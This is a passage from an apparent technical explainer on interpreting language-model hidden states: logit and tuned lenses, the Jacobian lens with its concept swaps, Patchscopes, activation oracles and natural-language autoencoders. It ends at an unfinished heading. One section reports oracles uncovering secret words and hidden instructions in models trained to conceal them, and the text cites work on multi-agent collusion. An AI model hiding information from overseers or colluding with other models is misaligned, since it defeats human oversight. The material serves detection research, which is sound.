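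Belrose and colleagues also repeated the gradient measurement on Pythia 6.9B. At every layer, at least 95% of updates pointed at least slightly toward lower loss. The cosine between the update and the gradient, which would be −1 for a perfect step of gradient descent, was never more negative than about −0.05. That is much stronger alignment than chance would produce in a space with so many dimensions, but even at −0.05, only 0.25% of the update's squared length lies along the gradient. Some of the mismatch is unavoidable, because the gradient depends on the actual next token, which the model often can't know. Still, most of each update must be doing something other than directly improving the current prediction.

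When they removed single layers from the same model, only the first was crucial, and removing any other barely affected the predictions. This fits refinement, but it would also happen if several layers built the same feature, since the model could then do without any one of them.

### Guess-then-refine

Gupta and colleagues proposed a more specific version of the refinement view, which they call guess-then-refine. On this account, early layers produce common words as statistical guesses, and later layers replace them with words that fit the context.

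They applied tuned lenses to GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B as the models read Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. The ten most common tokens make up about a quarter of the text but more than three quarters of the lens's top tokens after Pythia's first layer. Around 80% of these early top tokens differed from the model's final prediction. On average, determiners such as "the" first reached the top at around layer 5, and nouns, verbs and adjectives shortly before layer 20.

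Gupta and colleagues found a different pattern when the models had to choose from fixed options. On exam questions with options A to D, all four letters rose to the top ranks in the first half of the layers, but their order kept changing after that. Gupta and colleagues interpret this as the models collecting the valid options and then reasoning about which one to pick.

They tested this interpretation without the lens by copying the last position's hidden state from a question about sentiment into a run on an exam question. The model still answered with a letter when they copied an early state, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied a late one. In three of the four models, the tuned lens predicted fairly accurately where this switch would happen. It failed in Llama 3 8B, where "neutral" ranked among the top tokens on sentiment questions even though it wasn't an option.

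The copying experiment shows when the last position has taken in the information it needs from the question. If the state is copied before that point, later attention layers can still read the exam question at earlier positions and overwrite the copied state. But the experiment doesn't show that the later layers were computing a choice between A and B. To test that, we would have to replace a preference for A with a preference for B and see what the remaining layers do.

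### Common words without a guess

Gupta and colleagues explain the early common words by saying that the first layers have little information about the context, so the best strategy is to rely on word frequencies. They suggest that the model learns this strategy in pre-training. They are right that it is the best strategy, but it is the translator that is trained to follow it. The layer 1 translator is trained only on predictions made from layer 1, which pre-training never scores.

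Suppose the hidden state contains no information at all. The translator then has to give the same distribution $q$ for every input. If $p_x$ is the model's final distribution on input $x$ and $\bar{p}$ is the average of these distributions, the translator's expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_x \,\|\, q)\big] = \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_x \,\|\, \bar{p})\big] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar{p} \,\|\, q).$$

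The first term doesn't depend on $q$, and the second is zero when $q = \bar{p}$. The translator therefore does best by always giving the model's average prediction, in which common tokens rank first.

For example, suppose a model's final output is, with certainty, "the" on four of ten prompts, "Paris" on three and "Rome" on three. If an early layer's state is empty, the best reading of it on every prompt is 40% "the", 30% "Paris" and 30% "Rome". The top token is therefore always "the", which differs from the final output on six prompts. The early layer would seem to have guessed "the" and the later layers to have refined that guess, even though the state contained no guess.

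Real states after layer 1 contain at least some information about the current token, enough to make "York" likely after "New". But where that information is weak, the top prediction will depend largely on token frequency.

Gupta and colleagues ran several checks for a similar problem, that the tuned lens might be biased towards common tokens. In one, the lens gave each token about the same average probability as the model's final layer does. The translator with the empty state would pass this check perfectly, since 40%, 30% and 30% are the model's averages. They also argue that a biased translator would favour common tokens at every layer, because all the translators have the same training objective. But later states contain more information, so a translator should rely less on token frequency there.

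In their best check, they retrained the translators, cutting the contribution of "the" to the loss by a factor of 1,000. In Pythia-6.9B, "the" was still the second most frequent top token in the early layers. If a translator could output any distribution for an empty state, the retraining should have made "the" very rare.

A translator is more constrained than that, because its result must still pass through the output head. Liu and colleagues found that common tokens share a direction in the unembedding matrix. A translator that moves states along this direction to raise the scores of commas, "of" and "and" will tend to raise the score of "the" as well, even if it gets almost no reward for that. The early states may really favour "the", but this check doesn't establish it.

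A better control would be to train a translator on mismatched pairs, with the hidden state from one passage and the final prediction from another, so that it can't learn anything about the context. If this translator ranked common tokens first about as often as the real one does, their dominance would be weak evidence about layer 1. We could also remove from an early state whatever makes the lens show "the", then check whether the later layers behave differently.

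The same doubt applies to the finding that determiners appear early. A lens that gives "the" by default will be correct from the start whenever the model ends up choosing "the".

### What the second half of the layers does

Better evidence for refinement comes from experiments that don't need a translator. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and recorded how the updates of the later layers changed. If $F_k$ is a later layer's normal update and $\tilde{F}_k$ is its update when the model skips the earlier layer, the effect is

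$$\frac{\lVert F_k - \tilde{F}_k \rVert}{\lVert F_k \rVert}.$$

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model could greatly change the later layers' updates. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less, although it affected the model's predictions about as much. When layers were skipped only at earlier positions, those in the second half had almost no effect on later positions, apart from a few layers near the top. The logit lens's readings also began to approach the final prediction around the middle of the model.

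The first half of the layers seems to gather and combine information, and the second half seems mostly to adjust the next-token prediction. Jastrzębski and colleagues found a similar division in image classifiers. Csordás and colleagues used only ten maths word problems in their main experiments, but they report supporting results from other Llama and Qwen models.

It is less clear whether the second half refines a guess. Refinement suggests that each layer responds to the current prediction and improves it. But if layer 60 adds nearly the same update when layer 50 is missing, it isn't correcting much of what layer 50 left behind. The later layers may instead make mostly separate contributions that add up to the prediction. Skipping one layer may also be too small a disturbance to reveal any correction, so a useful test would be to greatly change the prediction at layer 50 and check whether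 the remaining layers reverse the change.

Csordás and colleagues also expected harder problems to use later layers. A layer can build only on results from earlier layers, so a longer chain of steps should need more depth. If $e_\ell$ is the effect of skipping layer $\ell$, they measured the average depth of the computation as

$$d = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell \, e_\ell}{\sum_\ell e_\ell}.$$

This score did not rise with the difficulty of maths problems or with the number of steps in factual questions. They conclude that the models don't break a problem into parts and combine the results. The measurement doesn't fully support that conclusion, because an average over all layers could miss an intermediate result that matters in only a few of them. Two or three steps may also fit into the first half of the model. When they trained small transformers from scratch on arithmetic, however, later steps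 used deeper layers.

Gupta and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that models use more depth for harder tokens. Belrose and colleagues similarly found that the tuned lens tended to need more layers to settle on an answer for the examples a model took longest to learn in training. But both groups measured how early we can forecast the output, whereas Csordás and colleagues measured how much each layer affects the computation. We may be able to forecast "the" at layer 5 even if the remaining layers affect the computation as much as they would for "Louvre".

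Csordás and colleagues also trained linear maps to predict the hidden states of a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters from those of one with 1.5 billion. The best predictions came from layers at the same relative depth, such as halfway through both models. The researchers take this to mean that the larger model spreads the same computation over more layers, in smaller steps. But the maps might work just because both models have similar information about the text at similar stages. If the researchers' interpretation is right, what one layer does in the small model may take several layers in the large one, and the large model may not compute the answer in any single layer.

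## The Jacobian lens and unspoken intermediate results

A tuned lens is trained to predict the model's output, so on the spider prompt its training rewards showing "eight", not "spider". In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a readout better suited to finding intermediate results like "spider". Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, also multiplies the hidden state by a matrix before applying the output head. This matrix records how changes to a layer's hidden states affect the model's final states on average, and it isn't trained to predict anything.

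### From a small change to an average effect

Suppose we run a model on a prompt and add a tiny vector $\delta$ to the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. Later positions can read this state through attention, so the change may affect the final state at $t$ and at any later position $t'$. If $\delta$ is small enough, the effect is close to linear:

$$\Delta h_{L,t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} \, \delta .$$

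The Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Each entry measures how much one number in the final state changes when we change one number in the earlier state.

The Jacobian differs between prompts and between pairs of positions. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over every position $t$, every $t'$ from $t$ onwards, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens, drawn from text similar to what models see in pre-training:

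$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

This gives one matrix per layer, which can then be applied to any hidden state from that layer:

$$\mathrm{JLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U \cdot \mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which leaves the state unchanged, this is the logit lens. To see what the logit lens leaves out, we can differentiate the sum of updates at a single position:

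$$\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_\ell} = I + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} \frac{\partial F_k}{\partial h_\ell}.$$

The identity $I$ represents what the residual connections carry forward, and the sum represents how the later layers' updates respond to the state. The logit lens keeps only $I$. Few updates remain near the end of the model, so the two lenses mostly agree there, but they can give very different readings in earlier layers.

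Gurnee and colleagues measured the effect one layer before the final layer in Claude Sonnet 4.5, their main test model, because including the final layer sometimes made the readouts noisier. Judging by its title, a post cited in *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) also argues that the J-lens shouldn't target the final layer by default.

### Why the average matters

The Jacobian for a single prompt depends on what the model does with the state in that prompt. Suppose a direction in the hidden state stands for "spider", and that adding to it has the following effects on the logits, now or later in the text:

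| What the text goes on to mention | Share of prompts | Effect on "spider" | Effect on "eight" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The animal's name | 50% | +2 | 0 |
| Its number of legs | 10% | 0 | +3 |
| Neither | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | +1.0 | +0.3 |

On a prompt about legs, the averaged Jacobian ranks "spider" first, because text that involves a spider mentions the animal more often than its number of legs. The Jacobian computed from that prompt alone would rank "eight" first.

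This works only if the later layers use the same content differently in different contexts. If they always convert one thing into another, the J-lens, like the tuned lens, shows the output instead of the intermediate result. In one version of the toy model, for example, the last layer always turns the Rome component into "Paris". The Jacobian is then the same on every input and equals the matrix that the tuned lens learned, so the J-lens also gives "Paris" 72% after layer 1.

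The two lenses that need no training also show different things. The logit lens shows what the model would output if the remaining layers added nothing. The J-lens shows which words the state disposes the model to produce, now or later. Barez and colleagues describe it as decoding "computational dispositions". *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) describes the target as information that a model does not output but could if asked.

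Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 without writing it out while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At the token "ook", in the middle of "crookedly", the J-lens gave "arithmetic" in the earlier layers where its output was readable, then "nine", then "seven". In the last few layers it gave "edly", the next token. "Nine" is the intermediate result, 3², and "seven" is the answer, though both would be wrong as predictions of the next token.

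### The J-space

The rows of $W_U J_\ell$, one for each token, are called J-lens vectors. Before normalisation, a token's score is the dot product of its J-lens vector with the hidden state. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows that, for small movements, moving the state along a token's vector is the steepest way to raise that token's score on average. Researchers can therefore use the same vectors to read a state and to change it.

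There are more tokens than numbers in a hidden state, so we can write almost any state as a weighted sum of J-lens vectors, usually in many different ways. To find the vectors that matter, Gurnee and colleagues looked for a good approximation of the state that uses only a few vectors, typically 25 or fewer, with no negative weights. The J-space is the set of all vectors that we can write exactly under these restrictions, and a state's J-space component is its approximation.

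They chose 25 J-lens vectors because, in a typical state, adding more improved the approximation no more than adding random directions would. The J-space component never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the states.

Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues point out in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that several tokens may describe different aspects of the same thing, so 25 active vectors may represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them ranked in the top 25 at any one position, counting each word's best rank across the readable layers. At a single layer, only one or two did.

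### Three steps of an arithmetic problem

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which it correctly completed with 49. The model has to add 4 and 17 to get 21, double that to get 42, and add 7, but it wrote neither 21 nor 42.

Layer numbers are percentages of the model's depth, so layer 71 is 71% of the way through. None of the three results appeared in the first third of the layers. All three then rose through the ranking together. The number 21 reached the top at around layer 71, followed by 42 about eight layers later and 49 only in the last few layers.

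This order alone could be misleading, since numbers close to the answer may become more likely towards the end. To test the order, they changed each result at one layer at a time without using the J-lens. They averaged the hidden states over many prompts in which the first sum came to a number other than 21, subtracted the average for prompts in which it came to 21, and added the difference to the hidden state.

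Replacing 21 with another number changed the model's answer to match, but only around layer 71. Replacing 42 worked around layer 79, and replacing 49 worked only in the last few layers. Each result affected the answer at about the depth where the J-lens showed it. Replacing 21 in later layers presumably had no effect because the model had already used it to compute 42.

A further experiment on Sonnet 4.5 shows that these numbers play different roles. The researchers swapped the J-lens vectors of two numbers, or of two operations, and checked whether the model gave the answer that the rest of the calculation would produce after the swap.

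| Swap | Answer that became most likely | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 42 for 63 | 70 | 63 + 7 |
| 21 for 63 | 133 | 63 × 2 + 7 |
| "doubled" for "tripled" | 70 | 21 × 3 + 7 |

The swaps provide evidence that a grid of readings can't. The model doubled 63 only when 63 replaced 21. If the vector for 63 only pushed the model towards outputting some particular number, the first two swaps should have given the same answer.

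The J-lens revealed only part of the calculation. Swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect on the answer, so the model seems to do the first addition outside the J-space. Swapping the 7 made the expected answer more likely but not the most likely.

The steps also come late. In Opus 4.5, the multiplication uses a result that reaches the top only at layer 71, whereas Csordás and colleagues found little sign of such dependence in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B. This is one prompt on a different model, so it doesn't contradict their general finding, but their averages could miss a step like this.

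### Replacing the spider

For the spider prompt, Gurnee and colleagues confirmed that the J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the output. When they then swapped "spider" for "ant", the model's top output changed from "8" to "6".

To make such a swap, let $V$ be a matrix whose two columns are the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant". The amounts of each in the state are $c = V^{+}h$, where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. If $\sigma(c)$ is the same pair of amounts in reverse order, the new state is

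$$h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big).$$

The part of the state perpendicular to both vectors stays the same. The researchers made this change at every position and over a range of layers, so we can't tell from the result which position the model relied on.

They also tried 50 prompts that require a similar unspoken step, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer changed to match the replacement in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In another example, they asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small". Swapping the English words "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer" changed the Chinese answer from "big" to "long".

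The J-lens vector for "spider" may contain some of the vector for "8", in which case the swap would partly replace the answer itself. To check for this, the researchers compared swapping the intermediate results with swapping the answers, starting at different depths. Swapping the intermediate results took effect a median of about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model used them before it had computed the answers.

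Another test is to make the same replacement in prompts that ask different things. Replacing "France" with "China", for example, should change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Gurnee and colleagues tried this with countries, months, animals and number words, although these prompts named the item directly. Across 16 types of question, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, and doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101.

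The success rate varied a lot between categories. At normal strength, 42 of 48 swaps worked for countries, but few worked for animals and none of the 48 worked for number words. Most failures occurred when the original word's J-lens vector was only weakly present in the state. We therefore have good evidence that different computations use the same representation of a country, but the evidence for animals is much weaker, even though the spider swap worked.

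### How much of the work the J-space does

A successful swap doesn't show that the J-space is special, since some other representation of "spider" might have worked just as well. To test this, the researchers built a vector for each intermediate result without using the J-lens. For each result, such as China, they averaged the states over prompts that implied it in different ways, then subtracted the average over all the intermediate results. They split each vector into a J-space component and a remainder, and repeated the swaps on 90 prompts.

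| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors for the two words | 60% |
| J-space component | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space coordinates held fixed | 6% |

The J-space component accounted for only about 10–15% of the averaged vectors' variance, but swapping it changed twice as many answers as swapping the rest.

In the last row, the researchers fixed only the state's J-space coordinates for the original concept at their values from the normal run, so later layers could not replace "China" with "France" in the J-space. The drop from 28% to 6% therefore suggests that the remainder mostly works by changing what later layers write into the J-space. The remainder could still be important, since it may hold information that the model needs before it can write the intermediate result there.

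The researchers also removed J-space content more broadly, erasing the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position except those for words the model was likely to output next. When they did this over a wide enough range of layers, accuracy on the two-step prompts fell to nearly zero. Accuracy on maths word problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer immediately. The researchers suggest that a model that writes down its intermediate results depends less on holding them in the J-space.

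### Comparing the three lenses

Gurnee and colleagues compared the logit lens, tuned lens and J-lens on six sets of prompts with known intermediate results. These included two-step questions, arithmetic, questions in other languages and rhyming couplets. Each intermediate result was a single token that appeared in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. They scored each lens by that token's best rank across layers at a chosen position.

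The J-lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step questions and substantial for arithmetic and other languages. The tuned lens did worse than both. On one two-step prompt with the answer "red", the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens gave meaningless fragments before layer 58 and then "Mars" and "red". The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 on.

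| | Logit lens | Tuned lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix applied to the state | None | Trained to match the model's output | Average effect on later states |
| Top tokens on the Mars prompt | Fragments, then "Mars", "red" | "red" from layer 38 | "color", "Mars", "red" |
| Finding intermediate results | Second | Worst | Best |
| Predicting the next token | Second through most layers | Best | Worst through most layers |

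The researchers say that the tuned lens first narrows down what kind of word the answer will be and then gives the most likely word of that kind. "Mars" appeared in some of its readings, but further down the list. The tuned lens did especially badly on the couplets, where the next token at the chosen position was a line break. Belrose and colleagues had trained it to predict the model's final output, and it was doing that here, so this test shows that it is the wrong tool for finding intermediate results, not that it predicts badly.

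There is a simple reason why the J-lens is a poor forecaster. If we approximate the later layers by a linear function plus a constant, we get

$$h_L \approx J_\ell h_\ell + c .$$

The J-lens leaves out $c$, which makes its forecast worse. For example, if the later layers added the same vector to every state, $J_\ell$ would be the identity, and the J-lens would have the same bias as the logit lens. But $c$ is the same for every input, so it contains no information about a particular state.

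The tuned lens includes a constant, $b_\ell$. Gurnee and colleagues found that removing it in the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers made the tuned lens's readings almost identical to the logit lens's. We would expect this if the common words that tuned lenses show in early layers come from the constant and not from a prediction in the state. However, Gurnee and colleagues didn't test the models in which Gupta and colleagues had found those words.

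Erasing the J-lens direction for an intermediate result in a two-step question changed the model's output distribution about twice as much as erasing the logit-lens or tuned-lens direction. Swapping J-lens directions also changed the answer more often.

The comparison tested whether a lens could find an intermediate result that should be there, but not how often it shows a plausible one that the model hasn't computed. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that some J-lens readouts make no sense to them, even in the layers where the lens usually works, and that they haven't measured how common these are. We need such a measurement before relying on a readout for a prompt whose intermediate results we don't already know.

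### What the J-lens still assumes

The logit lens assumes that intermediate layers use the same coordinates as the final layer. The J-lens instead assumes that one linear map can describe what the later layers do on average. Averaging can hide content whose effect depends on context. Suppose a direction represents that a question contains "not". Increasing the activation along it might raise the score of "yes" on half of all prompts and lower it by the same amount on the rest. The average effect would be zero, so the J-lens would not show it, even though the model relied on the direction on every prompt.

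The Jacobian also measures the effect of very small changes, but the lens multiplies it by the whole hidden state. Later layers may respond differently to "spider" at full strength than to a slight increase in it.

The J-lens still needs a single token for each concept. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and "photosynthesis" appears at best as "phot". *Silent Dissent* (2026) applied both the logit lens and the J-lens to Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. It partly worked around the single-token limit by counting a name as found if the first token of any of its main words ranked highly, but this makes names that share a first token hard to tell apart.

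Gurnee and colleagues tried a different solution, the template lens. For each of about 12,700 words, Claude wrote passages that ended just before the word would appear. The researchers averaged the model's states at the ends of these passages and adjusted for what the states had in common with those for other words. The resulting vectors worked about equally well for intermediate results of one to four tokens, whereas the J-lens did much worse on words with more tokens. For example, swapping the vector for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven" changed the model's answer about the composer's nationality from Russian to German. But in early layers the template lens sometimes showed the final answer instead of the intermediate result, much as the tuned lens does, probably because both are built using what comes next.

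Even with a complete vocabulary, the lens would produce an unordered list of concepts. A readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how those concepts are related. It could come from a state representing that spiders have eight legs, or from one representing a question about whether they do. Chalmers's distinction between concepts and propositions suggests that the words alone aren't enough to show what the model represents.

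### The first third of the layers

In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens gives mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues call the layers from about 38 to 92 the workspace, because readouts there tend to contain abstract concepts that persist over several positions. After layer 92, the readouts mainly show the next token.

It is unclear whether the early noise comes from the model or the method. The early layers may be processing things such as grammar, before the model has computed anything it could readily put into words. Or they may already contain such content in a form the J-lens can't read. The lens summarises the effect of all the remaining layers in a single matrix, and an early layer has the most layers after it.

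The J-lens vectors vary less in the early layers, where they lie mostly within a small part of the space of possible states. This makes it harder to tell words apart with the lens, but it is consistent with both explanations: the early states might have few effects on later words, or they might have many that cancel out in the average.

One experiment, which measured hidden states without using the J-lens, provides some evidence that the model itself changes at around layer 38. The researchers completed sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" with a blend of two countries' embeddings, then measured whether the hidden state at that position was closer to the state for one country or the other. In the early layers, the state changed smoothly as they varied the proportions of the blend. From around layer 38, it was usually close to the state for one of the countries and switched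 sharply between the two.

This suggests that layer 38 is a real boundary in how the model processes an ambiguous word. But earlier layers may still contain something the model could put into words. When the country was unambiguous, its name began to appear in the J-lens after only a few layers.

### Tests on other models

Most of the results so far come from Anthropic's models, whose internals outside researchers can't inspect. But Gurnee and colleagues published their code, and others have tried the method on open models. Anthropic says in its introduction to the *External commentary* that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind independently replicated some of the findings on an open model.

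A comparison of the J-lens with the logit lens on the two smallest versions of GPT-2 gave a less favourable result. The author describes themselves as a beginner who is neither an AI researcher nor a developer, and used AI to help write all the code, but the checks were sensible. For instance, when the identity matrix replaced $J_\ell$, the code gave exactly the same results as the logit lens.

The main test was how highly each lens ranked the model's top prediction for the next token. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers of the smallest GPT-2. In the next size up, it did better at 1 of 23 layers, but the typical ranks there were 220 and 221, which is nearly a tie. The J-lens was also worse at predicting the tokens one to five places further on.

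The first result is consistent with Gurnee and colleagues, who found that the J-lens was the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token. The test of later tokens is more relevant, because the J-lens averages over effects on later positions. But many of those tokens will be commas and words like "the", and an intermediate result such as "spider" may never appear in the text, in which case showing it would count as a mistake in both tests. To test whether the J-lens reveals intermediate results in GPT-2, we would need prompts with known intermediate results that such a small model can use.

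The small amount of data probably isn't the cause. The author averaged over 30 sequences and later 150, and with only 10 sequences the J-lens found intermediate results in Sonnet 4.5 better than the other lenses did. In addition, the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2.

One follow-up test shows that these rankings can mislead. When the author set all but the largest 1% of the entries in each $J_\ell$ to zero, the J-lens won at 7 of 11 layers, but it did so by favouring common tokens regardless of what the hidden state contained. Across all 60 test prompts, it had only nine different top tokens, all of them filler such as commas and spaces.

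*JLence*, one person's reimplementation of the method, gives more encouraging results for Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion. The answer to one prompt was the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located. By layer 25 of 42 in the larger Gemma model, the J-lens ranked "Paris" first, with "France" close behind. The logit lens did not rank "Paris" highly until layer 31.

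However, "Paris" is the answer to this prompt, and "France" is the intermediate result. Finding "Paris" earlier is useful for predicting the output, but the tuned lens also does this when it skips to the output. The tower is so closely associated with Paris that the model may not need to identify the country first. The high rank of "France" is better evidence of an intermediate step, but showing that the model used it would require a swap on this prompt.

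*JLence* also found that swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency, as it had in Sonnet 4.5. In the largest Gemma model, the same swap also changed the answer for the capital of Germany from Berlin to Beijing. The vector for "France" apparently contained much that applies to European countries in general. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the answer for Germany stayed the same.

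The reimplementation did not show that multi-step reasoning depends especially on the J-space. In the largest Gemma model, removing a set of J-space directions lowered performance on multi-step reasoning by 36%, but removing the same number of random directions lowered it by 32%. The author suggests that the effect appears only in much larger models. The difference in method may also explain the result, since this test removed the same 40 directions from every state, whereas Gurnee and colleagues chose the strongest J-lens vectors separately at each position. Repeating their procedure on open models of several sizes would help separate these explanations.

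## Asking a model to describe a hidden state in words

All the lenses so far give a score for each token, so even the J-lens can show only an unordered list of words. Researchers have also used language models to describe hidden states in sentences. They insert a state into a model where a word would normally go and have the model write about it. The text can name things that have no token of their own and show how two concepts are related. However, the describing model also has its own knowledge, so it may write something plausible that the hidden state never contained.

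### Inserting a state into another prompt

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, introduced a way to have a model describe a hidden state in words without any training. They run a model on one prompt and copy the hidden state at a chosen layer and position. They then run the model on a second prompt containing a placeholder, such as "x", and replace the placeholder's hidden state with the copy. The model continues the second prompt as if "x" stood for whatever the copied state represents.

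In one example, the first prompt was "Diana, Princess of Wales", and they copied the state at its last token. The second prompt listed three names with a short description of each, then ended with "x". They inserted the state at the same layer it came from, and Vicuna 13B wrote a description of "x":

| Layer | Description (shortened) |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Country in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | Country in Europe |
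| 4 | Title of female sovereigns or queens consort |
| 5 | Title of the wife of the Prince of Wales |
| 6 | Diana, Princess of Wales, first wife of Prince Charles |

In the first three layers, the state seems to represent only Wales. By layer 6, it contains enough information from the earlier words to identify Diana. The logit lens would help little here, because it works badly in early layers and almost any word could follow her name.

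If the state at layer 6 identifies Diana, the remaining layers can supply the fact that she married Prince Charles, as they would for any prompt with her name in it, so the state itself doesn't have to contain that fact. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that later computation can add information. The second run can't read the original prompt, though, so anything it uses from that prompt must come through the state.

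Later layers can add knowledge, which affects how we should read the researchers' results on facts. In one example, they inserted the state for "United States" into "The largest city in x" and checked whether the model wrote "New York City". This worked significantly better than a linear probe on six of 12 types of question. For the chief executives of companies, its accuracy was 48%, compared with 5% for the probe. But the researchers had selected facts that the model already knew, so its later layers could have retrieved many of the answers. The comparison also favored insertion. An inserted state was scored as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in the next 20 tokens for at least one choice of insertion layer, while the probe made only one prediction and was often trained on fewer than 40 examples.

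If we use Patchscopes to insert a state at the layer it came from, the same layers process it next as in the original run, so an early layer doesn't need to share its coordinates with the output head. The method does assume that those later layers can decode the state in an unfamiliar prompt. The placeholder can also interfere, because its original states remain in the layers below the insertion point, where later positions can read them. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suspect that this interference is why descriptions got worse when they used states from after about layer 5.

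### Training a model to answer questions about states

A model may describe inserted states better if it has practised. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of several models to answer questions about hidden states. The prompt for such an oracle contains the layer number, one or more placeholders and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, a program adds the inserted state $v$ to the placeholder's own state $h$, scaled to the same length:

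$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

The training set had about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about instructions given to an assistant, such as to talk like a pirate. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement was true. In the third kind, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the ones whose states it received. The researchers knew the correct answers because they had the original text.

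The oracle learns to read states from three depths, so those states don't need to share coordinates with the final layer. The method instead assumes that an oracle trained on questions with known answers will also be right when nobody knows the answer.

To test this, Karvonen and colleagues used models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In the Taboo test, 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B each gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. On a test with hidden instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. On one of the three secret-keeping tests, however, the oracle did worse than the best method that didn't look inside the model, which was to have the model complete a sentence like "The secret is".

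An oracle can also infer an answer that the original model never computed. Given states from a film review, it might reconstruct the text and judge the sentiment itself. A correct answer would show that the text was recoverable, but not that the original model had judged its sentiment. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) gives this as a reason oracles are hard to evaluate. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) proposes having one model reconstruct the text from the state and another answer questions from the reconstruction alone. This makes the source of an answer clear, but the answer then depends on what the second model can infer, not on what the original model had worked out.

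Karvonen and colleagues ran another test in which reconstructing the text wouldn't help. They fine-tuned models on facts about 100 invented people, then gave them prompts containing only a name, such as "My name is Maria Silva". The oracle had to answer questions such as what her favourite food was. It had never been trained on these facts, so it had to find them in the states. For the open models, the oracle was right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for an untrained copy of the model. For Claude Haiku 3.5, it was right 35% of the time.

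These results show that oracles can recover information absent from both the prompt and their own training, but most of their answers were wrong. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess when they have little information, because their training doesn't teach them to express uncertainty.

### Rebuilding a state from its description

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by scoring a description on whether it can be turned back into the original state. Their method uses two modified copies of the model. The verbalizer receives a hidden state $h$ and writes a description $z$ of a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to produce the original state. Training lowers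 the average squared error,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2\big],$$

where $R(z)$ is the reconstruction. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of each state, and training makes it more likely to write those that lead to good reconstructions.

The researchers report the fraction of variance explained, which compares the error with that of always guessing the average state $\bar h$:

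$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2\big]}.$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and the average state scores 0.

This objective doesn't require the description to be readable English. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and added a penalty to keep the verbalizer close to that style. Claude saw the text but not the hidden states, and was told to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. The verbalizer therefore first learns to describe hidden states from Claude's guesses about another model, and the researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

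After this preparation, the fraction of variance explained was 0.3–0.4. Further training raised it to 0.6–0.8 in three Claude models. The descriptions also became more useful on five tests with known answers, although some gains were small. On a classification test, for example, accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

The verbalizer learns to read states from one layer, and the reconstructor learns to rebuild them from the descriptions, so neither depends on the output head's coordinates. But if we trust the descriptions, we assume that a description good enough to rebuild a state is also accurate.

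### A description can identify a state without being true

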